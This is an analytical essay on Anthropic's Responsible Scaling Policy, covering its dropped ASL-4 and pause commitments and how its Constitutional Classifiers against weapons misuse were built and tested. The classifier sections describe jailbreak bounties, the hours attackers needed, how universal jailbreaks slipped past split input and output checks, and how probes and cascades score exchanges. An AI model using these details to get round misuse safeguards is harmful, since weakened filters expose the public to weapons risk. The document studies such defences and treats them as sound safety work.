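The laws also came partly from the voluntary commitments. Karnofsky says that a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation is a requirement to have something like an RSP. He has found that lawmakers are more willing to require what companies already do. If so, a developer that improves its security to comply with SB 53 is responding indirectly to commitments that Anthropic and others made voluntarily. Those commitments would then have affected the industry, but this would not show that the developer's own commitment had changed its behaviour.

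### Would a business block weapons questions?

Supporters can reply with Karnofsky's point that blocking weapons questions is an odd goal for a business. This reply is much stronger for classifiers than for weight security, where it is weak because any company has reason to protect its most valuable property.

A sceptic can answer that a company would be ruined if terrorists used its model to make a biological weapon, and that businesses often pay to avoid rare disasters. That is a good reason to take some precautions, but Anthropic already had its ASL-2 protections, and a company thinking only of its reputation might have stopped there. Government pressure also does not explain why Anthropic went further, because the 2023 pledges asked companies to test for weapons risks without requiring them to block dangerous answers.

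The reply does not address the convictions of employees, who may want a classifier because they fear the disaster more than the market does. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards over fears about biological weapons, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Worried employees at all three companies could have demanded these safeguards once they saw the test results. But all three companies also had safety frameworks, which could also explain why they added the safeguards.

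The sceptical view is weakest on timing. For a classifier to be ready when the worrying test results arrived, someone had to start work on it while the danger was still hypothetical, and employees' convictions are a weaker explanation for that. Anthropic's leaders might have insisted on an early start without a policy, but the RSP gave them a standing reason to do so.

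## The view that the commitments give way when safeguards are late

A safety framework gives a company's leaders a reason to start work early only if they expect to follow it. Anthropic wrote its own policy and can rewrite it, so when a safeguard is due, it can build the safeguard, change the rule, or judge that its model has not reached the threshold. The deadline creates pressure to build only if the other two options are less attractive.

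Suppose finishing a safeguard would delay a launch by a month, while changing the policy would take three months of internal argument and bring a week of bad headlines. The company will build the safeguard. If the safeguard would take three years, changing the policy looks easier. Judging the model to be below the threshold can be easier still, because the company runs most of the tests itself and the results are often ambiguous.

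In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a test gave warning of ASL-3 abilities, it would activate the required security measures before training any further. If the measures were not ready, it would pause and study the model. If staff then concluded that the test had been too cautious, they would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. This was sensible, because a badly designed test shouldn't stop a company permanently. But an outsider would struggle to tell a company correcting a bad test from one avoiding a result that would keep training paused.

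Changing the policy does take effort. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. Karnofsky spent about a year getting the 2026 rewrite through. Smaller amendments can be much quicker. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers only about a week before it launched the first model that had to meet the standard.

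### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In 2023 Anthropic had worked out what ASL-3 required but not what the next level would require, so it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would decide which abilities called for ASL-4 and design tests to give warning of them, so that it would always have rules for its next model.

In October 2024 Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds. It dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, explaining in its changelog that keeping it "would add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. In the same revision Anthropic added two thresholds that it expected to require ASL-4: the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, and the ability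 to speed up AI progress dramatically. The security standard would have to stop thieves with the resources of a state, but Anthropic left most other details to a future update.

Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered detailed warning tests, and that these were still missing. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, and pointed to its formal process for changing them.

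Anthropic had followed that process, and releasing Claude Opus 4 did not breach the policy then in force. But the promise was meant to apply when ASL-3 arrived, and Anthropic withdrew the promise just before that. Its explanation is a good reason to stop grouping thresholds into levels, but a weaker one for not publishing a warning test for each threshold it had just named. Anthropic did have an early checkpoint for AI research, which was the ability to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

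Writing definitions and tests takes less work than building a security programme, so the effort involved probably doesn't explain the delay. But once Anthropic had defined ASL-4, it would have had to meet that standard. In 2026 Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A definition in keeping with that spirit would have set a target that the company did not know how to reach.

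### The widening escape clause

Anthropic always kept some freedom to relax its protections, and it gave itself more over time.

| Policy | When Anthropic could go ahead without the full protections | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, where Anthropic's own AI could help in defence | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
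| October 2024 | When another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world | Admit the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| February 2026 | Whenever it judged the benefits to justify the risks, unless it had a clear lead or all its relevant competitors had strong protections | Explain the decision in a public Risk Report, with approval from the board and the trust if the case relied heavily on competitors' risks |

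In 2023 Anthropic specifically refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. A year later, it added a clause saying it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It put the clause in a footnote and left it out of its list of the most notable changes.

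Karnofsky replies that escape clauses were part of the idea from the start. METR had proposed one in 2023, and he never wanted responsible developers to slow down while others raced ahead. The October 2024 clause brought the RSP closer to METR's proposal, but Anthropic had presented its policy as something firmer. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, described the RSP as measures the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the RSP as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections.

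Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all of these commitments conditional in principle. They also note that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Since February 2026 it has begun with weaker requirements, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The end of the implied promise to pause

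Anthropic originally said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its protections fell behind. In the rewrite of February 24, 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

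Anthropic gave three reasons why the old plan no longer worked, including inconclusive testing and a political climate hostile to regulation. It called the testing problem a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Evidence like this was unlikely to persuade governments and competitors to act.

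The third was that one company might find the higher requirements impossible to meet. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that calls its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. But for its most demanding thresholds, Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, and Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old ASL-4 security standard. The report therefore doesn't show that ASL-4 was impossible. Karnofsky's own judgement is better evidence. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or offered its models only in very limited settings.

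Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in situations other than those it had listed, and by July it was promising to "strongly consider pausing" in such cases. The wording describes what the company might do but doesn't give its staff a deadline.

No ASL-4 deadline had arrived when Anthropic changed the rule, but Karnofsky thought that one could arrive fairly soon.

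### ASL-4 preparation and the pressure to stay below the threshold

Karnofsky, who was inside the company, saw that the ASL-4 requirements didn't create the urgency that the ASL-3 work had, and that the new goals were daunting and abstract. Apart from trying long shots, the company could only improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow technical progress would postpone the deadline. Meanwhile, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

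The deadline still created pressure, but it fell on the people assessing the models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. Karnofsky expected the public to gain little from such a pause or slowdown, because the evidence of danger would not convince anyone else to stop. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections would be strong enough in time. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

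That is believable, but Karnofsky was close to the decisions and outsiders have no good way to check. Anthropic's conduct over ASL-3 gives the claim some support. In May 2025 it applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the protections were ready when it made that decision, so caution was far less burdensome than a pause would have been. The company's honesty would have faced a harder test if a worrying result had come when the protections were still a year away.

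In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had the impression that Anthropic was already relying mostly on arguments it found reasonable when it released Claude Opus 4.6, before it rewrote the policy. Such arguments can be honest, but a company with weak tests has to rely on judgement, and that is where incentives can do the most harm without anyone noticing.

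Anthropic kept changing the thresholds after it had removed the threat of a pause. It revised the one for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. A suspicious reader could see this as another way to avoid crossing the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. This explanation is more plausible because the company had less to lose from crossing the threshold by then. Some of the earlier changes may also have come from real difficulty in defining the danger.

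### The critics who expected the change

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has said for years that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed hackers. He recalls telling its employees that they would change the ASL-4 standard before they had to meet it. He reasoned that attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades and that almost no large project had ever achieved such protection. He says the employees told him they were aiming for it and were ready to pause if they failed.

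Habryka described this prediction after it had come true, although he named someone who could confirm it. Habryka also set up a public prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, predicted a substantial chance that they would. Mowshowitz reports that by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero. Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He has since said that he was defending the clarity of the text and had not promised that it would never change.

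Other sceptics made broader predictions. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary policies work for a time, but that competition overrides them as companies approach human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, claimed after the rewrite that companies break promises of expensive safety measures "as soon as the bill comes due". He could recall only one exception, which did not involve Anthropic. The ASL-3 protections count against a claim that broad, because Anthropic promised them in 2023 and put them in place even though they took a lot of staff time and annoyed some customers.

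Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, objected that people make commitments so that others can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable. He also accused Anthropic and its staff of using the RSP to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this criticism. Thomas said that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. But Thomas argued that voluntary commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that the rules worked. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like the 2026 policy as early as January 2025, while Anthropic was still describing the RSP as a public commitment.

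Dropping requirements when safeguards are late can slow work on safeguards as well as reduce trust. Engineers who expect the company to drop a requirement have little reason to finish the safeguards on time, even if everyone outside the company still believes in the requirement.

### Was it better to revise the promise?

Karnofsky thinks the first version of almost any policy will be poor, and that people should judge a revision by whether it improves safety. If he had known that others would treat the original RSP as unchangeable, he would have argued for a much less ambitious one. He also concluded from the ASL-4 work that making a promise that can't be kept does harm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued.

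Habryka describes a different harm. He recalls people in AI safety who thought it vital for American companies to stay ahead of China. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If he is right, the commitment led people to base their plans on a safeguard that nobody knew how to build.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it could not follow, and Mowshowitz thinks it was right to say so in advance. Both still want the company held accountable for making the promise.

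Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had in 2026. It could have kept the promise and paused when protections were late, but it would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but that would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures. They prefer the third option, though they accept that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They were less worried about this than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

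Anthropic could also have published its new goals at once and kept the old promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this might not have been a mistake, but he feared it would leave staff with two incompatible plans, and that dropping the promise at the last moment would teach other companies to abandon their own promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have added less demanding unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing especially capable models. Such promises can put pressure on a company without requiring a breakthrough.

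The third option may well have been the best one left. But that doesn't support the claim that the old promise would have produced ASL-4 safeguards, because withdrawing a requirement reduces the pressure on engineers even when the reasons are good.

### Near deadlines and distant ones

If this view is right, commitments would speed up work on safeguards that are affordable and close to completion, because building them is easier than changing the rule. They would have no lasting effect on safeguards that are distant and very expensive. Companies would also tend to keep the requirements they already meet and relax others shortly before those requirements take effect. Anthropic's decision to retain its ASL-3 protections and drop its promise to meet ASL-4 fits this pattern. If a developer held back a valuable model for many months because a safeguard was late, that would be strong evidence against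 this view.

This view becomes true by definition if a safeguard counts as affordable whenever a company builds it and too expensive whenever the company gives up. A fair test needs a cost estimate made before the deadline, and early estimates can be badly wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic described its required safeguards as achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it already expected some models to need protection against state-level thieves.

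## Misuse classifiers at Anthropic, from promise to deployment

Anthropic delivered one safeguard that it had promised before it knew how to build it. In September 2023, it promised to make its future ASL-3 models resistant to determined misuse. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks were easy to find at the time, and almost anyone could use them. Twenty months after making that promise, the company released a model protected by classifiers similar to ones that had taken skilled attackers dozens of hours to defeat.

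In 2024 Anthropic started a bug bounty program, paying outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. That October it published an outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards. In January 2025 Sharma, Tong and colleagues published a working design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A month later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. It judged the model far enough below the CBRN threshold, but the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected a successor to approach or cross the threshold.

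Anthropic then decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and that it expected to revise them repeatedly and wanted to get started. Anthropic ran a trial bug bounty in which testers attacked the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a version that takes much less compute to run.

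The decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most informative step. If Anthropic had waited for Claude Opus 4's test results and they had been worrying, it would have had to delay the model while engineers finished the classifiers. Preparing early protected the launch date. This is the pressure Joseph described. But Anthropic also did more than its policy required, and a company with worried leaders might have done the same without a policy.

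### How the classifiers work

The design starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, but they allow explanations of common medicines, household products and high-school chemistry. A classifier trained without the permitted subjects tends to block too many harmless questions.

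A language model then writes a large number of examples. This model has not been trained to refuse requests, so it will produce both forbidden and permitted questions and answer them all. Software translates and rewords the examples to make more, and another model invents new attacks to add. The researchers also include harmless conversations supplied by contractors. To cover a new danger, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

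They train two classifiers, which are themselves language models, on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the main model's answer as it is generated, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer immediately if the estimate rises above a cut-off. Because the check runs during generation, users don't have to wait while the system checks a finished answer.

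Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and the output classifier's estimates for the first four tokens would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer stops at the third token, and the lower fourth estimate makes no difference. In service, then, what counts is the highest estimate so far. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training, but gradually, because using the highest estimate from the start can make training unstable. They scored the classifier at every token on

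p = (1 − ω) × (current estimate) + ω × (highest estimate so far)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through that change, with ω at 0.5, the fourth token in the example would count as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The training penalises the classifier for the gap between this number and the correct label for the whole answer, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not.

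### The first test and its cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without protections. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, so they reported the effort as over 3,000 hours.

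None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions. When the researchers counted only answers about as detailed as the unprotected model's, the best tester had answers to six questions, obtained over several attempts. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer.

To show how much partial success would help an attacker, the researchers imagined a weapons project as a chain of steps, with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. In a ten-step chain, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. This holds only if the steps are independent, and they may not be, since an attacker who succeeds at one step may have found a method that helps with the next.

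The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The much better figures that people usually quote from the paper are for a different system, which the researchers built from a smaller model to block misuse related to chemical weapons. That system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. It stopped more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but no human testers had attacked it.

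In January 2025, Anthropic had one system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack and another that was practical to deploy, but it had not yet shown that a single system could be both robust and practical. Its researchers had good reason to think one could, because an improved version for the original weapons questions refused about 1.7 percent of traffic and did better than the prototype on a sample of the testers' earlier attacks. But the testers had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the comparison favored the newer system.

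A later public challenge was less reassuring. Anthropic asked people to get past classifiers meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Those four each took an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average.

### What Anthropic counted as enough

The ASL-3 standard required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably read this in several ways. Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone make and use a weapon, and to place significant obstacles along them. It did not think the policy required perfect protection, or protection against every unlikely route.

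Experts had told Anthropic that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the company concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities mostly intact. Extracting one isolated fact does not defeat this kind of protection.

Anthropic also counted on fast repairs. In a test on old attacks, staff produced a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and checked it in another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Training on the earlier half of the attacks reduced the success rate of the later half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but it also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, an attacker could still have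 6 to 12 days of access, but could not rely on having it on any particular day.

Anthropic settled on this reading when it already had classifiers, and it fits what those classifiers could do. The four people who won the public challenge would have shown that the safeguard was inadequate under Amodei's stricter 2023 test.

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were also smaller than the ones people had attacked in the large tests, and the company had set them to block less of the harmless traffic, so it warned that they might be weaker. They blocked 98.3 percent of stored attacks, compared with 93.1 percent for the earlier system. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before the launch, and Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

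Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a model without protections, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. The people with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than both other groups. Those with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though technical problems gave them an extra day. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might reduce a model's abilities less.

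### A cheaper and stronger second version

Cunningham and colleagues first attacked the earlier design and found a structural weakness. One classifier read only the user's message and the other read only the answer, so a harmful exchange could pass both if each half looked harmless alone. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the message that prompted it. Serious failures became rarer, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more compute to run.

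To reduce the computation required, Anthropic used a cascade of classifiers. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. In the first version, about 10 percent of traffic went to the larger classifier.

In the final version a linear probe replaced the small classifier. A linear probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes and turns them into a score. The main model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, and so the two work better together. For the roughly 5.5 percent of exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, the system calculates

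final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe's training labels apply to whole answers, but two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to give the shared paragraph a 50 percent chance of being harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. A position with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe then receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

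Human testers attacked each system to try to get answers to eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a serious failure of the system if it obtained at least half-detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious failures | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
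| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. Most of the improvement in the refusal rate came before the new design. The first paper reported 0.38 points, and the separate classifiers in the table were already down to 0.073 percent. The new design's rate was 0.05 percent, measured on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

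There is promising but limited evidence that the final system is more robust. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. At the failure rate of the separate classifiers, they would have found between three and four in the same number of attempts. The difference could be partly due to luck or to changes the researchers made to the questions and payments between some of the tests.

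No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Four testers had found one for the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average, and another had found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the first cascade, nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But bounty results depend on who takes part and how much money is on offer, and expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote.

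Successful attacks often make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

### Evidence that the policy caused the work

Sharma and colleagues wrote in a footnote on the first page of their 2025 paper that they did the work "as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments". A company's researchers have reason to describe their work as fulfilling its policy, but they wrote this a year before Anthropic had to defend the policy's record in the 2026 rewrite, so it is better evidence of motive than later recollections. The footnote is consistent with Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).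 Anthropic's safeguards report likewise describes the ASL-3 standard as a commitment to solve a hard technical problem.

The choice of models also suggests that Anthropic was following its policy, which called for ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 because its results did not come near the threshold. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid headlines about chatbots and weapons, it would have had reason to give both models the stronger protections. But a company that was simply worried about dangerous models might also have given them only to Opus 4, since the classifiers cost money to run and Sonnet 4 seemed less dangerous.

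The scope of the first deployed classifiers is harder to interpret. They covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering adding some others. Such a narrow filter looks more like an attempt to reduce one particular catastrophic risk than like ordinary content moderation, in which companies try to block many kinds of offensive or illegal material. But the threshold in the RSP also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's own public challenge had been about chemical ones. If Anthropic had been guided only by the wording of its promise, the first classifiers should have been broader. It seems to have followed its judgement about which weapons AI was most likely to help with, and it could have built a biological filter on that basis without a policy.

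Sceptics can also point out that Anthropic's ASL-2 standard already required automated detection of misuse and a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks. Engineers can also make a crude filter quickly by instructing an existing language model to look for dangerous content. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of this, and all of them were less robust than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless traffic and cost more to run. A company without a demanding standard could still have deployed one without developing anything stronger. Without the policy, Anthropic would therefore most likely have deployed a weaker filter, perhaps even earlier, and the policy probably made the most difference to the filter's strength.

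Commercial motives explain much of the second version. A company that runs a classifier on every conversation will want to cut the cost to 3.5 percent of what it was, whatever its reason for running the classifier. The desire to save money would not have produced the first version, which added nearly a quarter to the computation and earned no revenue. That desire may help keep the classifiers in place, because a safeguard that costs almost nothing needs much less support inside the company to survive. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that it had carried out ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", which suggests it no longer regarded the classifiers as a serious burden.

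The delay between the first paper and the launch has two possible explanations. Anthropic had an affordable design in January 2025 but did not use it to protect Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The RSP did not require it to, and a company acting purely from conviction might have switched the classifiers on as soon as it could. But the design dealt with chemical weapons, and staff still had to adapt it to biology, test it and get the rest of the company to run it, so some of the delay was probably unavoidable. The policy set a deadline for that work and gave Anthropic little reason to finish sooner.

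### Did Claude Opus 4 need them?

Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that it had not.

Most tests measure what the model knows, but the threshold concerns what a person can do with its help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, published soon after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem with the tests behind Anthropic's decision. A model may answer written questions better than a virologist but still be little help to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish.

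Trials with novices come closer to showing whether a model would help someone acquire a weapon. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a model without safeguards as well. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, though writing a plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists no such trial at the other six.

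*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work, run by a research group called Active Site. The group recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what novices could do with the abilities that Anthropic's classifiers were meant to restrict.

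Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and were trained only in safety and in using AI models. To succeed, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

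The trial was too small, given how few people succeeded, to be good evidence that the models were not yet dangerous. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

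Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent managed to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members than of the other group reached each intermediate step, with few exceptions. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

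The trial also differed from the danger that the threshold describes. Karnofsky's example of a novice had six months and $50,000, whereas these participants had 156 hours, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials. Having to obtain everything and set up a laboratory would make a real project harder, but a real attacker would also have more time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board.

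The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was probably separate from the one by Hong and colleagues. Six days after they released their results, Karnofsky wrote that results from the Anthropic-supported trial were still forthcoming, and Anthropic does not appear to have published them.

The evidence about Claude Opus 4 is therefore mixed. Without protections it helped novices write better plans, but a similar set of models gave novices little measurable help in finishing the laboratory work. Anthropic's wording for the threshold, "significantly assist", could mean significant help with planning or that many more novices would succeed. Claude Opus 4 may well have crossed the threshold in the first sense, but probably not in the second.

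By September 2026, Anthropic was no longer relying on uncertainty about whether its models had reached this threshold. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), notes that Anthropic treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. This is a decision about how to treat the models, and it does not establish when the first of them became dangerous.

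### How early the classifiers were

The classifiers' lead time depends on which Claude model first crossed the threshold. The calculation below starts from May 22, 2025, when the classifiers went into service, and covers only biological weapons.

| When a Claude model first crossed the threshold | Lead time |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if the tests understated its abilities | 87 days late |
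| May 22, 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | None, since both arrived on the same day |
| After February 24, 2026, when Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk | More than nine months |
| September 2026, with one of the models that Anthropic then treated as able to help novices | About sixteen months |

The RSP in effect used the second date, because doubt was enough to trigger its requirements. But the resulting lead time of zero is weak evidence of how fast the company worked. Anthropic chose the launch date and had promised not to release such a model without protection. If the classifiers had been three months late, Anthropic could have launched the model three months later, and the lead time would still have been zero. Outsiders could detect the delay only if they knew when the model was finished, which they rarely do.

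The first date is possible but has little support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude Opus 4 on the relevant tests, and even the later model gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Those results make the later dates more plausible, at least if the threshold refers to finished weapons. On that reading, Anthropic deployed the classifiers long before they were necessary, partly because its policy required it to act even when it was unsure whether they were needed.

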